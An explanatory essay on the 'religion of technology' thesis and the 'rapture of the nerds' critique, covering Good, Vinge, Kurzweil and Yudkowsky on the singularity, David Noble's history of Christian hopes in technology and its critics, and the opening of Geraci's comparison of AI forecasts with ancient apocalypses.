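# The religion of technology thesis and the "rapture of the nerds" critique

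## What does it mean to call a technological forecast a religion?

The religion of technology thesis is the claim that Western hopes for technology carry on Christian hopes that humanity will recover a lost perfection, that the body will stop dying, and that history will end. The historian David Noble, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci and the political philosopher John Gray have each defended a version of it. One of their main examples is the forecast that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and change the world beyond recognition. Science-fiction readers make the same comparison when they call that forecast "the rapture of the nerds".

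Whether the comparison is fair depends on which religious idea and which forecast the critic has in mind. There are several of each.

### The Fall and the last days

Christians use the name "the Fall" for the first humans' disobedience in the Garden of Eden and its consequences. One consequence was hard work. In the Biblical Archaeology Society's *Genesis 3:14–19*, God punishes Adam by cursing the ground he will have to farm. It will grow thorns and thistles, and God tells him that "by the sweat of your face you shall eat bread" until he dies and returns to dust. God then drives the couple out of the garden because, according to Biblia's *The First Sin and Its Punishment*, the man already knows good and evil and might now eat from the tree of life and live forever.

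Genesis contains little about what Adam was like before the Fall, and the story fits badly with an Adam who could not die, since God expels him to stop him living forever. Later theologians added detail. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas counted immortality and God-given knowledge among the gifts that Adam lost. In *Question Eighteen* of his disputed questions on truth, he asks whether Adam's children would have had full knowledge of all things, as Adam did, which assumes that Adam had it. He answers in *Of the Condition of the Offspring as Regards Knowledge* that the children would have had to learn, but would have learned without difficulty. Together with the rule over the animals that God grants to humans in the first chapter of Genesis, these traits make up Adamic perfection, which consists of knowledge, immortality, ease and dominion over nature. Adam comes into a debate about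 machines because a person might want any of these four things from an engineer or a doctor.

Eschatology is the doctrine of the last things, meaning the end of history and the final fate of humans and the world. A person can have an eschatology without expecting to see any of it happen. Apocalyptic believers think that the present order will soon fall and that a perfected one will replace it. The word "apocalypse" comes from the Greek for "unveiling". In the centuries after the Babylonian exile, Jewish writers developed the apocalypse as a literary genre, in which a supernatural being shows a human intermediary the secrets of the cosmos or the future.

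Millenarians expect a long age of perfection on this earth. Christian millenarians take its length from the book of Revelation, where the saints reign with Christ for a thousand years. Christians have never agreed on how literally to read this. Augustine read the thousand years as a symbol, and his reading prevailed for centuries. In the twelfth century, the abbot Joachim of Fiore revived the belief that the millennium would take place on earth and taught that the end was near.

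The Rapture is a narrower and much younger idea. Paul writes in his first letter to the Thessalonians that believers still alive at Christ's coming will rise into the clouds to meet him. Around 1830 John Nelson Darby, a leader of the Plymouth Brethren, turned this into a separate event, in which Christ takes the faithful away before seven years of tribulation and leaves everyone else to endure them. The doctrine spread widely among American evangelicals. The phrase "rapture of the nerds" therefore compares the singularity to a doctrine that most churches, including the Catholic, Orthodox, Lutheran and Anglican churches, do not teach.

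### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The technological vocabulary starts with an argument that I. J. Good, a British statistician, made in a lecture at IBM. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) argues that once a machine is good enough, it can design a better one. An "explosion" will follow, in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology and people no longer need to work. Good would not predict whether this meant utopia or the extermination of the human race, because he thought it depended on how the machines handled the problem.

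Good published the famous version six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that humans needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

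He also believed that human survival depended on building it early, and he ended his abstract with a guess in religious language: "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." The deus ex machina is the god whom ancient dramatists lowered onto the stage to resolve the plot, and "in his own image" echoes the account in Genesis of God making man.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity" for what Good had described. In mathematics, according to the entry *Singularity* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the word means a point where a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving useful results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, listed four ways in which an intelligence greater than human might arise. Engineers might build it as a computer, a large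 network might "wake up" together with its users, a person might join so closely with a machine that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain itself. The greater intelligence would then drive progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences in still less time. Vinge compared the change with the rise of human life on Earth. Existing models of the world would stop working, and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

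Vinge committed himself to dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also said that if he was wrong, the growth of computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, nothing would ever wake up, and people would probably look back on a golden age that was also an end of progress. He thought human extinction was possible. He counted immortality among the best outcomes, but worried that a mind that lived that long would have to keep growing, and might end up with little fellow-feeling for the person it had once been.

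Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, gave the forecast its best-known dates. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He reaffirmed both in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Transhumanism and mind uploading are distinct from the singularity, though critics often treat them as part of it. Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome ageing, death and other biological limits. It is partly a view about what people ought to do, and someone who expected only slow, steady progress in medicine could hold it. Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a person's mind into a computer, by scanning the brain in enough detail to capture how it works and running the copy as software. This does not require an intelligence explosion either. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a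 future full of uploads, which might arrive before any superintelligent machine.

### Three claims under one name

By 2007, people were using "singularity" loosely, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who takes the intelligence explosion very seriously. He separated three claims that the word covered and gave each a modest form and a strong one (Yudkowsky, 2007).

In Kurzweil's version of the singularity, technological change accelerates because each advance helps produce the next, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form of this claim, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and a forecaster can use them to date future advances.

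In Vinge's version of the Singularity, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, the future can't be foreseen. In this view, once minds smarter than human ones exist, the world will become far stranger than most science fiction. In the strong form, it becomes completely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level, and the same is true of anything else a superior mind might do.

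Good's version, which is also Yudkowsky's, is self-improvement. Its strong form compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where the outcome depends on how many further improvements of similar size each improvement triggers on average. If that number is 0.9, one improvement sets off nine more in all, and the process dies out. At 1.1, each round is bigger than the last, and growth continues until it meets a physical limit. Researchers still work on this version. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions that need only better software, those that also need better chip technology, and those that need AI to improve chip production as well.

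Yudkowsky argues that the modest forms support one another but the strong forms tend to conflict. Someone who extends the present trend in computer hardware to 2099 is making predictions about a period in which Vinge thinks prediction fails. He is also assuming that the old pace will continue after machines start doing the designing, but on the self-improvement view, the pace should jump at that point.

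People still use the word "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declared that "we are now in the singularity", while describing it as part of one exponential curve with no single tipping point. His description fits accelerating change reasonably well, but it doesn't seem to include Vinge's wall.

The comparison with religion may fit one of these claims but not another. A forecast that people will have immortal bodies by a given date might be a promise of paradise, but a claim that nobody can foresee the future is not, on its face, such a promise.

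### Four claims in the word "religion"

Yudkowsky also listed a fourth meaning, voiced by an imaginary mocker who has read a blog post about a newspaper article about the singularity. The mocker reports that some crazy nerds think a huge nerd thing is going to happen, and says, "It's geek religion, man."

What has the mocker claimed? It could be any of four things, and an example of each makes the differences plain.

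- Descent, the claim that the forecast comes from religion: "People expect machines to end toil because Christians once taught that the useful arts could repair what Adam lost."
- Resemblance, the claim that it has the shape of a religious belief: "Like an apocalypse, the singularity sweeps away the present order and puts a perfect one in its place."
- Motive, the claim that people hold it for religious reasons: "People believe in mind uploading because they want a heaven to go to."
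- Discrediting, the claim that it is therefore less credible: "The singularity is a religious idea, so nobody should plan for it."

Any of these can be true while the other three are false. Babylonian scholars recorded eclipses because they took them for messages from the gods, and later astronomers inherited the records. A modern eclipse forecast therefore has some religious ancestry, but it does not read like scripture, the astronomer has no religious reason for making it, and its ancestry does not make it less reliable.

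A forecast can resemble a religious prophecy without having a religious origin or purpose. Astronomers expect the Sun to swell in about five billion years and scorch the Earth, and the second letter of Peter describes the elements melting with fire. But the physics of stars does not come from Peter, and astronomers do not accept it for the sake of their souls. The resemblance has no bearing on whether their calculation is correct.

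Good's case is less clear. He wrote of building a god in man's image, which at least echoes religious wording. But the phrase is weak evidence about his motives because, according to a Gizmodo article, he started from disbelief in God and gave God's existence a small positive probability only so that new evidence could change his mind.

People can also have a religious motive for expecting a technology to work when the technology neither descends from a religious doctrine nor resembles one. A doctor, for example, may expect a malaria vaccine to work because she trusts that God wants children to live, but anyone can check whether it works by reading the trials.

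Discrediting is harder to isolate, because it is an inference that must start from some link with religion. That link need not be descent, resemblance or motive. For example, an unbeliever might be paid to write a forecast of wheat prices for the newsletter of a sect whose members trust whatever they read there. Religion would play no part in the forecast's origin, its content or the writer's reasons. But none of the readers would catch his mistakes, which would be a reason to trust the forecast less.

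Critics sometimes liken a forecast to religion to discredit it, with very little supporting argument. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* opens with two things that smart people believe and he finds preposterous: the geneticist Francis Collins's belief that Jesus rose from the dead, and what Yudkowsky believes about machines. He makes the comparison without explaining where Yudkowsky's belief came from.

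The main critics emphasize different claims among the four. Noble mainly makes a claim about descent, tracing how European Christians came to see the useful arts as a way back to Eden. Geraci mainly makes a claim about resemblance, comparing ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with what he calls Apocalyptic AI, the belief that intelligent machines and mind uploading will bring a perfected world without death. He also thinks the older tradition helped produce the newer belief. Gray defends a secularization thesis, which holds that a modern idea such as progress is a religious idea without God. He combines claims about descent, resemblance and motive.

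The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the usual expectation about the singularity as "a kind of Transcendence stripped of mysticism", which is a resemblance claim made without mockery. It then quotes a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), who calls it "the Rapture for nerds". This phrase also states only a resemblance, but it implies the discrediting claim, because the joke is funny only to someone who assumes that the Rapture will not happen, and it invites the listener to assume the same about the singularity.

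## Did Western technology grow out of a hope of restoring Adam's perfection?

David Noble, a historian at York University in Toronto, spent some twenty years writing about how corporations and armies shape machines. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he turned to engineers' beliefs, arguing that for about a thousand years people in the West have developed technology expecting it to restore what Adam lost at the Fall.

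Noble argues that technology and Christianity grew up together, and that religious belief still pervades and motivates the whole technological enterprise. He means this "literally and historically", as he says in a passage from his introduction quoted in *The Religion of Technology* (2011), a post on L. M. Sacasas's blog The Frailest Thing. He rejects the mere comparison, common among other writers, of engineers to priests and gadgets to idols.

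For Noble's thesis to hold, Christians must have described the useful arts as a way back to Eden, which anyone can check in their writings. The description must also have led people to invent more than they otherwise would have, and the hope must still motivate research in laboratories where most of the staff don't go to church. The historian Keith Thomas reviewed Noble's book for The New York Review of Books in December 1998, under the title *God in the Computer*. He agreed that early scientists often had religious aims, but he did not think Noble had explained the technology of any century.

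### From Erigena to Columbus

Early medieval Christians expected little from the crafts. They thought tools distracted people from spiritual matters or, at best, consoled a fallen race, according to the critic George Scialabba's summary of Noble's starting point in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*. Noble traces the change in this view to the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who was at the court of Charlemagne's grandson, Charles the Bald. Erigena was the first to use the term "mechanical arts", according to The Frailest Thing's *Innovation, Technology, and the Church (Part One)*.

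Felix Stalder, in a review for the *Canadian Journal of Communication*, explains the argument that Noble found in Erigena. Adam's knowledge of the arts was part of what made him like God. The Fall obscured this knowledge without destroying it, so someone who studies and practises the arts recovers part of it and becomes a little more like God again. Christians who wanted to rise above this world had previously tried to withdraw from it, but this argument allowed them to pursue that goal through practical work, such as building a mill.

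In the twelfth century Hugh of St Victor, a canon in Paris, included the mechanical arts in his classification of knowledge. He ranked them lowest, but he also taught that they could help restore the divine likeness. A German monk who wrote under the name Theophilus held a similar view and left one of the best records of the period's workshop techniques. Meanwhile Benedictine monasteries were running watermills, windmills, forges, ore crushers and clocks, and Noble thinks the monks' religious regard for work helps explain why.

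Joachim of Fiore, the abbot who revived the belief in an earthly millennium, taught that knowledge would increase as the end approached. Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century Franciscan, combined this teaching with the older hope of regaining what was lost in Eden. In a passage that Sacasas quotes in The Frailest Thing's *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"*, Noble credits Bacon with thinking that the arts restored humanity's lost divinity and prepared it for the coming kingdom, and that their progress was a sign that the kingdom was near. Bacon also thought Christians would need inventions to withstand the Antichrist.

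Noble sees Christopher Columbus as an heir of this tradition. Kirkus Reviews' *The Religion of Technology* reports that Columbus believed the Orinoco was one of the rivers of Paradise and expected the end times within about a century. Missionaries had to reach the unconverted before then, and Noble argues that their zeal encouraged navigation, shipbuilding, metallurgy and weaponry. The evidence about Columbus's beliefs is good, but it doesn't by itself show that religion drove these improvements, because a captain could want a better ship to find gold as well as to win converts.

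### Francis Bacon, the Freemasons and Etzler

Noble's strongest evidence comes from seventeenth-century England. At the end of the *Novum Organum* (1620), the statesman and philosopher Francis Bacon explicitly links technology to the Fall. He writes that humanity lost both its innocence and its dominion over creation through the Fall, and that in this life religion and faith can partly repair the first loss, and the arts and sciences the second. In his utopia, *New Atlantis*, he later foretold the cure of diseases thought incurable and the making of new species.

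His followers included a circle of reformers around Samuel Hartlib, a German émigré in England. They regarded every step in the conquest of nature as a step towards the millennium, and cited the book of Daniel, which mentions an increase of knowledge in the last days. Charles Webster had studied the period at length before Noble, in *The Great Instauration* (1975), so this part of the thesis does not depend on Noble's work.

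Thomas nonetheless thinks that Noble conflates two beliefs. Many Christians of the time thought that the Second Coming and the Last Judgment were close. Far fewer were millenarians, who expected a thousand years of perfection on earth before the end. Only millenarians had an obvious religious reason to improve the world, because only they expected the improved world to last. Noble therefore can't assume that every preacher who expected the end supported technology.

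This objection only partly weakens Noble's thesis. Roger Bacon wanted inventions for use against the Antichrist, which is a reason to invent even if no thousand years of peace will follow. Francis Bacon's remark about repairing the Fall contains no date, so a reader could accept it and still expect history to go on indefinitely. Noble insists on the millennium, but the hope of regaining Adam's dominion doesn't depend on it and is easier to document.

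It is much less clear that this hope led people to build machines. Thomas doubts that Bacon's Puritan followers achieved much more in practice than scientists in France or the Netherlands who were not millenarians. Isaac Newton also fits the thesis poorly. He saw himself as a prophet, but Stalder notes that he had no interest in putting his knowledge to practical use.

Noble relies heavily on the Freemasons, a fraternity with roots in the medieval stonemasons' guilds, to connect the Puritans' hope to the engineers. Following the historian Margaret Jacob, he argues that they carried the religion of technology into a more secular age. He credits them with the central role in founding the École Polytechnique, which became the world's leading engineering school and educated some of the French prophets of industry. One was Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, who expected science to regenerate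 mankind and, according to Alex Trotter's 1998 review in the magazine *Anarchy*, called himself the Bacon of the nineteenth century.

Noble points out that in the United States, the railway-car manufacturer George Pullman, Henry Ford and the aviator Charles Lindbergh were all Masons. But so were a great many American men who did not work in technology. For membership to support his thesis, Noble would have to show that Masons were more common among engineers than among lawyers or grocers, or that Masonic engineers worked on different things from their colleagues.

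Noble draws even more eagerly on American utopians such as John Adolphus Etzler, a German immigrant who published *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men, Without Labour* in 1833. Etzler proposed to drive machines with wind, tides and sunlight, and he promised results within ten years. His title reverses the sentence of hard labour that God passed on Adam. The word "Paradise" shows that Etzler knew his audience's Bible, but not that he or his readers wanted ease because Adam once had it, since people can want to stop working without having heard of Adam.

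Edward Bellamy, who imagined the America of the year 2000 as a technological utopia, is Noble's main example from the end of the nineteenth century. But Bellamy's *Equality* (1897) compares the craze for ever more inventions to the epidemics of mad excitement that swept whole populations in the Middle Ages. Noble quotes this passage, which sounds a good deal like Noble himself. Bellamy evidently hoped that machines would transform society but thought his contemporaries' appetite for them was irrational.

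Some of Noble's biographical evidence is weaker. Samuel Morse did hope the telegraph would spread the Christian message, but Noble also mentions that Thomas Edison's wife joined Moral Re-Armament, a religious movement that took that name in 1938, seven years after Edison died.

### The bomb, the Moon, the mind and the gene

The second half of the book covers four twentieth-century projects, beginning with nuclear weapons. Noble believes that the catastrophes of the 1940s released a millenarian mentality that had been dormant.

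Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, code-named the first test "Trinity". Noble traces the name to a John Donne poem, in which he finds the restoration of Adam's original perfection. He suggests that American weapons scientists cast the Soviet Union as the Antichrist. He also compares the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California to a monastery, and says the laboratory's members expected annihilation and hoped to escape it in nuclear-powered spaceships.

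Thomas replies that Noble takes metaphors for beliefs. By the same reasoning, American engineers would be pagans, because NASA named its first crewed programme after Mercury, its Moon missions after Apollo and its Moon rocket after Saturn. The method that connects the bomb to Adam could also connect it to Shiva. Russell Seitz (1999) wrote to the magazine to object that the text associated with the explosion came from Hindu scripture, and he added, deadpan, that the earliest bombs markedly resembled the lingam, the emblem of Shiva.

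The bomb can also be explained well without either of them. Stalder, who admires the book, calls the chapter on the bomb the weakest of its modern chapters. He suggests this is because the government planned and organized the project centrally during a world war, which left little room for other motives.

Several prominent figures in the American space programme were religious. Wernher von Braun designed missiles for the Nazis and then rockets for the United States, where he became a born-again Christian. His commanding officer in the American programme, General John Medaris, became a priest. The Apollo 8 astronauts read from Genesis to a worldwide audience on Christmas Eve 1968, and Trotter notes that the reading was carefully planned. In 1969 Edwin Aldrin took communion on the Moon. According to *Of God and the Machine*, a friendly Los Angeles Times review of Noble's book, one brigadier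 general declared that the space and missile programme had no room for agnostics.

None of these is a metaphor, and Thomas's joke about Apollo does not apply to them. But Noble does not indicate how many people at NASA connected their work with their faith. Michael Barnes makes this complaint about the engineers and astronauts in a review for Metanexus, and repeats it about the geneticists. Barnes is a professor of religious studies, so he is unlikely to want religion left out of the story. Thomas guesses that the born-again Christians at NASA were an unrepresentative minority. He also notes that, as Noble admits, a 1970s plan for a Chapel of the Astronauts at the Kennedy Space Center came to nothing.

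The Soviet Union, which promoted atheism as state policy, put the first satellite and the first human being into orbit, but Noble mentions its programme only in passing. A defender of his thesis could make a stronger case by pointing to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who taught that humanity's task was to use science to raise the dead and settle them on other planets. As a young man, the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky knew Fedorov, though historians disagree about how much he took from him. Even if he took a great deal, Soviet officials paid for rockets mainly because they could carry warheads.

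Noble's history of artificial intelligence starts with René Descartes, who thought that people should try to free their immortal minds from their fallen bodies. Noble continues with George Boole, whose algebra underlies digital computing. Boole was intensely religious and believed that exploring the mind brought people closer to God. Noble then moves to twentieth-century researchers such as Hans Moravec, who hoped to escape death by copying minds into machines.

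Noble describes these researchers as stuck in a medieval world of Christian myth, but he also concedes that most of them professed to be agnostics or atheists. Both could be true if they inherited the hope without the faith. The evidence must then come from the way they talked, which is easy to misread. The Los Angeles Times reviewer, discussing this chapter, presents Alan Turing as affirming that the builders of thinking machines are instruments of God's will, who provide "mansions for the souls He creates". Turing did write this, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), but he was answering the objection that God gives souls only to humans. He had just said that he could accept no part of the objection but would reply to it in theological terms.

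The last case is genetic engineering. When one of the founders of the Human Genome Project called it a "vision of the grail", Noble took the phrase as a sure sign that medieval Christianity still shapes Western minds. His better evidence is that Francis Collins, who directed the project, belonged to an evangelical association of scientists, and that a speaker at a 1985 conference on mapping the genome announced that scientists had discovered the language in which God created life. But according to Trotter, Noble himself remarks that Jews and atheists make up a large share of the scientists in this field.

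Noble argues that medieval myths of making human life have fuelled the work, "consciously or not". Thomas did not know how to deal with this proposition, understandably, since it is hard to see what a geneticist could say or do that would count against it. If she mentions God, Noble can quote her, and if she never does, the myth may still influence her unconsciously.

### Five meanings of one phrase

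By the end of the book, the "religion of technology" covers people with very little in common, and Thomas counts at least five different things Noble means by it. Hugh of St Victor hoped to undo the effects of the Fall. Members of the Hartlib circle were preparing the world for the millennium. A devout NASA engineer might have held no theory about Adam or the millennium and simply assumed that God approved of his rocket. Someone who buys a washing machine wants an easier life, and this too can count as a longing for perfection. A biologist who designs an organism uses a power that people once reserved for God, which many Christians would consider closer to blasphemy than worship.

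If all five count, almost any example would support Noble's thesis. Thomas complains that Noble treats any attempt to improve the world as "perfectionist" and any fear of nuclear war, however rational, as "apocalyptic".

The looseness also hides how uneven the evidence is. Noble can document the wish to undo the Fall in Hugh and Francis Bacon, and personal piety among some astronauts. To connect the two, he needs to show that each generation passed a belief about technology to the next. The astronauts' piety doesn't show this, because a Baptist who prays before a launch might have got his faith from his parents and his interest in rockets from a magazine.

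Sacasas is sympathetic to Noble but reaches a similar conclusion. In The Frailest Thing's *Christianity and the History of Technology*, he concludes that Noble has found a religious veneer that often appears on technology and influences how people develop and adopt it, but has not distinguished the kinds of veneer or explained where they come from and what they do.

### Prophets, profits and generals

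Noble's practical aim was to explain why such powerful technologies so often fail to meet basic human needs. He concluded that the people behind them had never really been trying to meet those needs, because they wanted to transcend mortal needs altogether. In a passage that Stalder quotes, Noble describes this outlook as "inspired more by prophets than by profits" and calls it a menace. In his view, technologists lost in dreams of salvation either do not see or do not care about the harm that governments and companies do with their work.

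Noble also argued that this salvation was never meant for everyone. Sacasas quotes him on this in The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* and adds that it will go to the few who can afford it. Noble thought the dream excluded women in particular. He traced the masculine culture of engineering to the celibate men of the medieval Church. He said they hoped to restore Adam's perfection, but blamed Eve for the Fall and saw no perfection of hers to recover. He also read the interest in cloning as a wish for reproduction without women, though Trotter answers that cloning would work equally well without men.

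Noble wanted to separate technology from its religious foundation and turn it to worldly and humane ends, but he says very little about how. His advice also depends on his being right about why engineers build useless or dangerous things. If they do it because they long for Eden, talking them out of the longing might help, but if they build missiles because an air force is paying, the missiles would still get built even if every engineer lost their faith.

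In *America by Design* (1977), Noble blamed corporate capitalism for driving technology towards its own ends. In *Forces of Production* (1984), he argued that the US Air Force was behind the development of automatically controlled machine tools. Thomas points out that in *The Religion of Technology* he instead attributes the driving force to technologists' beliefs. Noble admits in passing that military and political pressure explains the huge spending on nuclear power, artificial intelligence and spaceflight, and that drug companies paid for much of the genetic engineering, but he never says how this affects his thesis.

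The accounts can be combined. Scialabba lists profits, power and fantasies of transcendence as the forces that have controlled technology. Generals decide which projects get money, while believers supply the proposals and work long hours for modest pay, and both could be necessary. If this is what Noble believed, he needed an example in which the dream of transcendence affected the result, such as a project that the believers built even though the generals did not want it, or one that stalled when the believers left.

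Sacasas offers a different defence, suggesting that projects as large as the Moon landing need a motive as strong as religious devotion because nothing weaker would justify the expense. But in his own example, the Cold War, two governments spent vast sums to avoid losing to each other, so fear of a rival is evidently a strong enough motive.

Thomas ends by conceding something close to Noble's practical point. He finds it disturbing that people with highly sophisticated technical skills and very unsophisticated moral and religious ideas can hold so much power, and he agrees with Noble that technology is too important to be left to them. Concern about who runs a weapons laboratory, for example, does not depend on any claim about Erigena.

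### Cause or justification?

Barnes proposes the reverse of Noble's explanation. He suspects that people in any culture want useful devices and afterwards justify them in whatever terms their culture respects. Western culture was Christian for a very long time, so the justifications were Christian. Omitting them also carried some risk, because a man who took too much interest in machines or nature could be accused of worldliness or even magic. As religion lost its public authority, people no longer needed religious justifications and used others.

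Roger Bacon's case shows how hard it is to tell the two explanations apart. He set out his plans for the sciences in a work he wrote for Pope Clement IV, whose support he wanted. He may have believed everything he wrote about the Antichrist, but he would have had good reason to mention the Antichrist to the pope even if the subject had not interested him.

Barnes also argues that Joachim's prophecy can't have caused the horse collar, the spread of windmills or several advances in glass-making, because they came before it. This is not quite fair to Noble, who starts with Erigena, some three centuries before Joachim, which makes the order of events less damaging to his case. But Noble then has to explain how a Latin-writing philosopher at a royal court influenced the people who made horse collars. The influence is at least as likely to have run the other way, and Scialabba mentions the suggestion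 that churchmen thought better of the useful arts because the horse collar and the iron plough had transformed northern Europe. The French medievalist Jacques Le Goff argued that, generally, economic and material conditions changed first, and theologians' attitudes to work and technology followed.

The best support for Noble's side comes from Lynn White, an American historian of medieval technology. White asked why Western Europe had overtaken both Byzantium and the Islamic world in technology by the late Middle Ages. Byzantium was Christian too, but White argued that Latin Christianity favoured action while Greek Christianity favoured contemplation. Soon after the year 1000, Western artists began to show God creating the world as a builder or craftsman, which Eastern artists never did. As Sacasas recounts, White also found a ninth-century illustration to Psalm 63 in which the wicked sharpen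 a sword on an ordinary whetstone while the righteous use a rotary grindstone with a crank. White concluded that the artist took technological progress to be God's will.

The ninth-century artist must have seen or heard of the grindstone before he drew the righteous using it. The picture is therefore evidence that Christians approved of a new device soon after they had it, which is what Barnes would expect.

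George Ovitt tested White's thesis in *The Restoration of Perfection* (1987), which Sacasas considers the most thorough study of the question. Ovitt found that medieval commentaries on the six days of creation described God as remote and transcendent as often as they described him as a craftsman, and that they usually treated humans as stewards of nature rather than its conquerors. The monks honoured labour as a way to become holy and keep the community fed. A monk who worked for the good of his soul had no particular reason to want more efficient tools. Benedictines were also willing to hand the work over to lay brothers or hired men when they could.

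Ovitt concluded that technology took off in the West after theologians lost control over labour and its tools. People could then judge a tool by what it produced instead of by its effect on the user's soul. He thought Church reformers had themselves brought this about by dividing society into those who pray, those who fight and those who work. On this view, the medieval Church helped technology mainly by leaving it alone. That is close to the opposite of Noble's thesis, even though Ovitt's work is the main specialist study behind Noble's medieval chapters. Noble draws on both White and Ovitt without telling his readers that they disagree.

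Noble has a good reply to Barnes, which is that a justification can become a cause. Suppose the first millers built their mills to save work, and monks later explained why mills pleased God. The explanation came too late to motivate those millers, but it might have protected the next ones from suspicion, won them an abbot's support and attracted clever young men who would otherwise have copied psalms. Barnes's own point about accusations of magic supports this reply. If inventors needed religious cover, those who provided it made invention easier. Religion would then have a real part in the history of technology, but a smaller one than Noble claims, because it removed an obstacle that religion itself had created.

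Noble's defenders can also ask their critics for a better explanation of why Europe was different. The Los Angeles Times reviewer thinks Noble supplies part of the answer. Around the year 1000 Europe was well behind China in technology, but by the sixteenth century, in the reviewer's judgement, it led the world in the most important fields. A religion that gave craftsmen a new dignity is a reasonable explanation for the change, but so are many other differences between Europe and China, and it is hard to separate their effects with only one Europe to study. China's earlier lead is also a problem for the theory, because the Chinese achieved it without the hope of restoring Adam's perfection.

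Thomas raises the same difficulty about Japan, whose inventiveness owes little to Christian millenarianism. Noble could answer that the Japanese, like the Soviets, took up an enterprise that Christians had already started. That is a fair answer if he is claiming only that Christianity started it, but he also claims that technology is still an essentially religious endeavour, and the Japanese evidently adopted the technology without the religion.

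Present-day statistics do not suggest that piety makes people inventive either. In *Forbidden Fruits* (2022), the economists Bénabou, Ticchi and Vindigni report that more religious countries have fewer patents per person. This is a correlation, and some of it might arise because scientific progress weakens religion. Noble also did not say that every kind of religious belief encourages invention. But he thought faith and technology were most closely linked in the United States, and the economists find the same correlation among American states.

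### A quarter of a million English books

Historians on both sides of this dispute rely on quotations, and someone who reads enough old books can find a quotation to support almost any view. Four economists tried to avoid this problem by using a computer to analyse 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) examined whether British culture before and during the Industrial Revolution showed a belief in progress, and whether that belief was associated with science and industry. They were not testing Noble's thesis, but their results bear on it.

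Almelhem, Kennedy and colleagues explained the method in a 2024 presentation at the Hoover Institution, when they had a smaller collection of 173,031 volumes. They used a statistical model to group words that tend to occur in the same books into 60 topics. One topic includes "god", "christ", "faith" and "sin", and another includes "acid", "heat" and "carbon". Each book has a weight for every topic, and its weights add up to one. The economists then picked out three clusters of topics, which they labelled science, religion and political economy, to see how far any book mixed the three.

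They also gave each book two scores. For the progress score, they counted words such as "advance", "betterment" and "improvement" and divided by the book's length. They used only words that were in English before 1643, the year of Newton's birth, to stop newly coined words from creating a false rise. For the industrial score, they took their vocabulary from the indexes of a five-volume Victorian handbook of machinery.

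According to the published version, the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. During the Enlightenment, books that combined science with political economy became more progress-oriented. From the eighteenth century on, books heavy in industrial vocabulary were also more progress-oriented, especially when they combined science with political economy. The 2024 presentation adds that works of pure science stayed largely neutral.

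Almelhem and colleagues' 2023 working paper dated the start of the separation to the seventeenth century, the age of Francis Bacon and the Hartlib circle, but that estimate has since been revised to a later date. The later date fits Noble's thesis better because it leaves a long period in which English authors wrote about science and religion in the same books, as Webster's research would lead one to expect.

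The later evidence fits Barnes's view. As Britain industrialized, scientific writers used less religious language, and the language of improvement became more common in books about science, trade and government. These writers seem to have justified machines by their usefulness to the nation. Noble can reply that secular vocabulary concealed the old religious hope, and word counts can't disprove this. But he then has to explain why that hope is hardest to find in print when British inventors were busiest.

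The word counts cover only authors, and many of the men who built engines never published a book. The counts also begin in 1500, long after Erigena and Hugh, who in any case wrote in Latin. The list of progress words includes "improvement" and "advance", which suit someone who expects the future to be better than anything before it. Someone who hoped to get back what Adam had would be more likely to write of restoring or regaining it, and his book could score close to zero. To look for Noble's tradition in these volumes, the economists would also need to count words such as "restore", "regain" and "paradise" in the books about machines.

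## How closely do forecasts of machine intelligence match ancient apocalypses?

Noble used a thousand years of history to connect modern engineers with Adam, but he had little evidence that each generation passed the hope on to the next. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a narrower comparison that readers can check against the texts. His article *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) compares popular books about robots and artificial intelligence with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world.

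Geraci's ancient sources are 1 Enoch, 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the book of Revelation. Jewish authors wrote 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch in the decades after the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem in 70 CE, and 1 Enoch collects visions that are mostly older. Paul wrote letters rather than apocalypses, but he expected Christ to return soon. Geraci asks what these authors had in common and looks for the same features in four modern books. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote two of them, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil wrote the other two, *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

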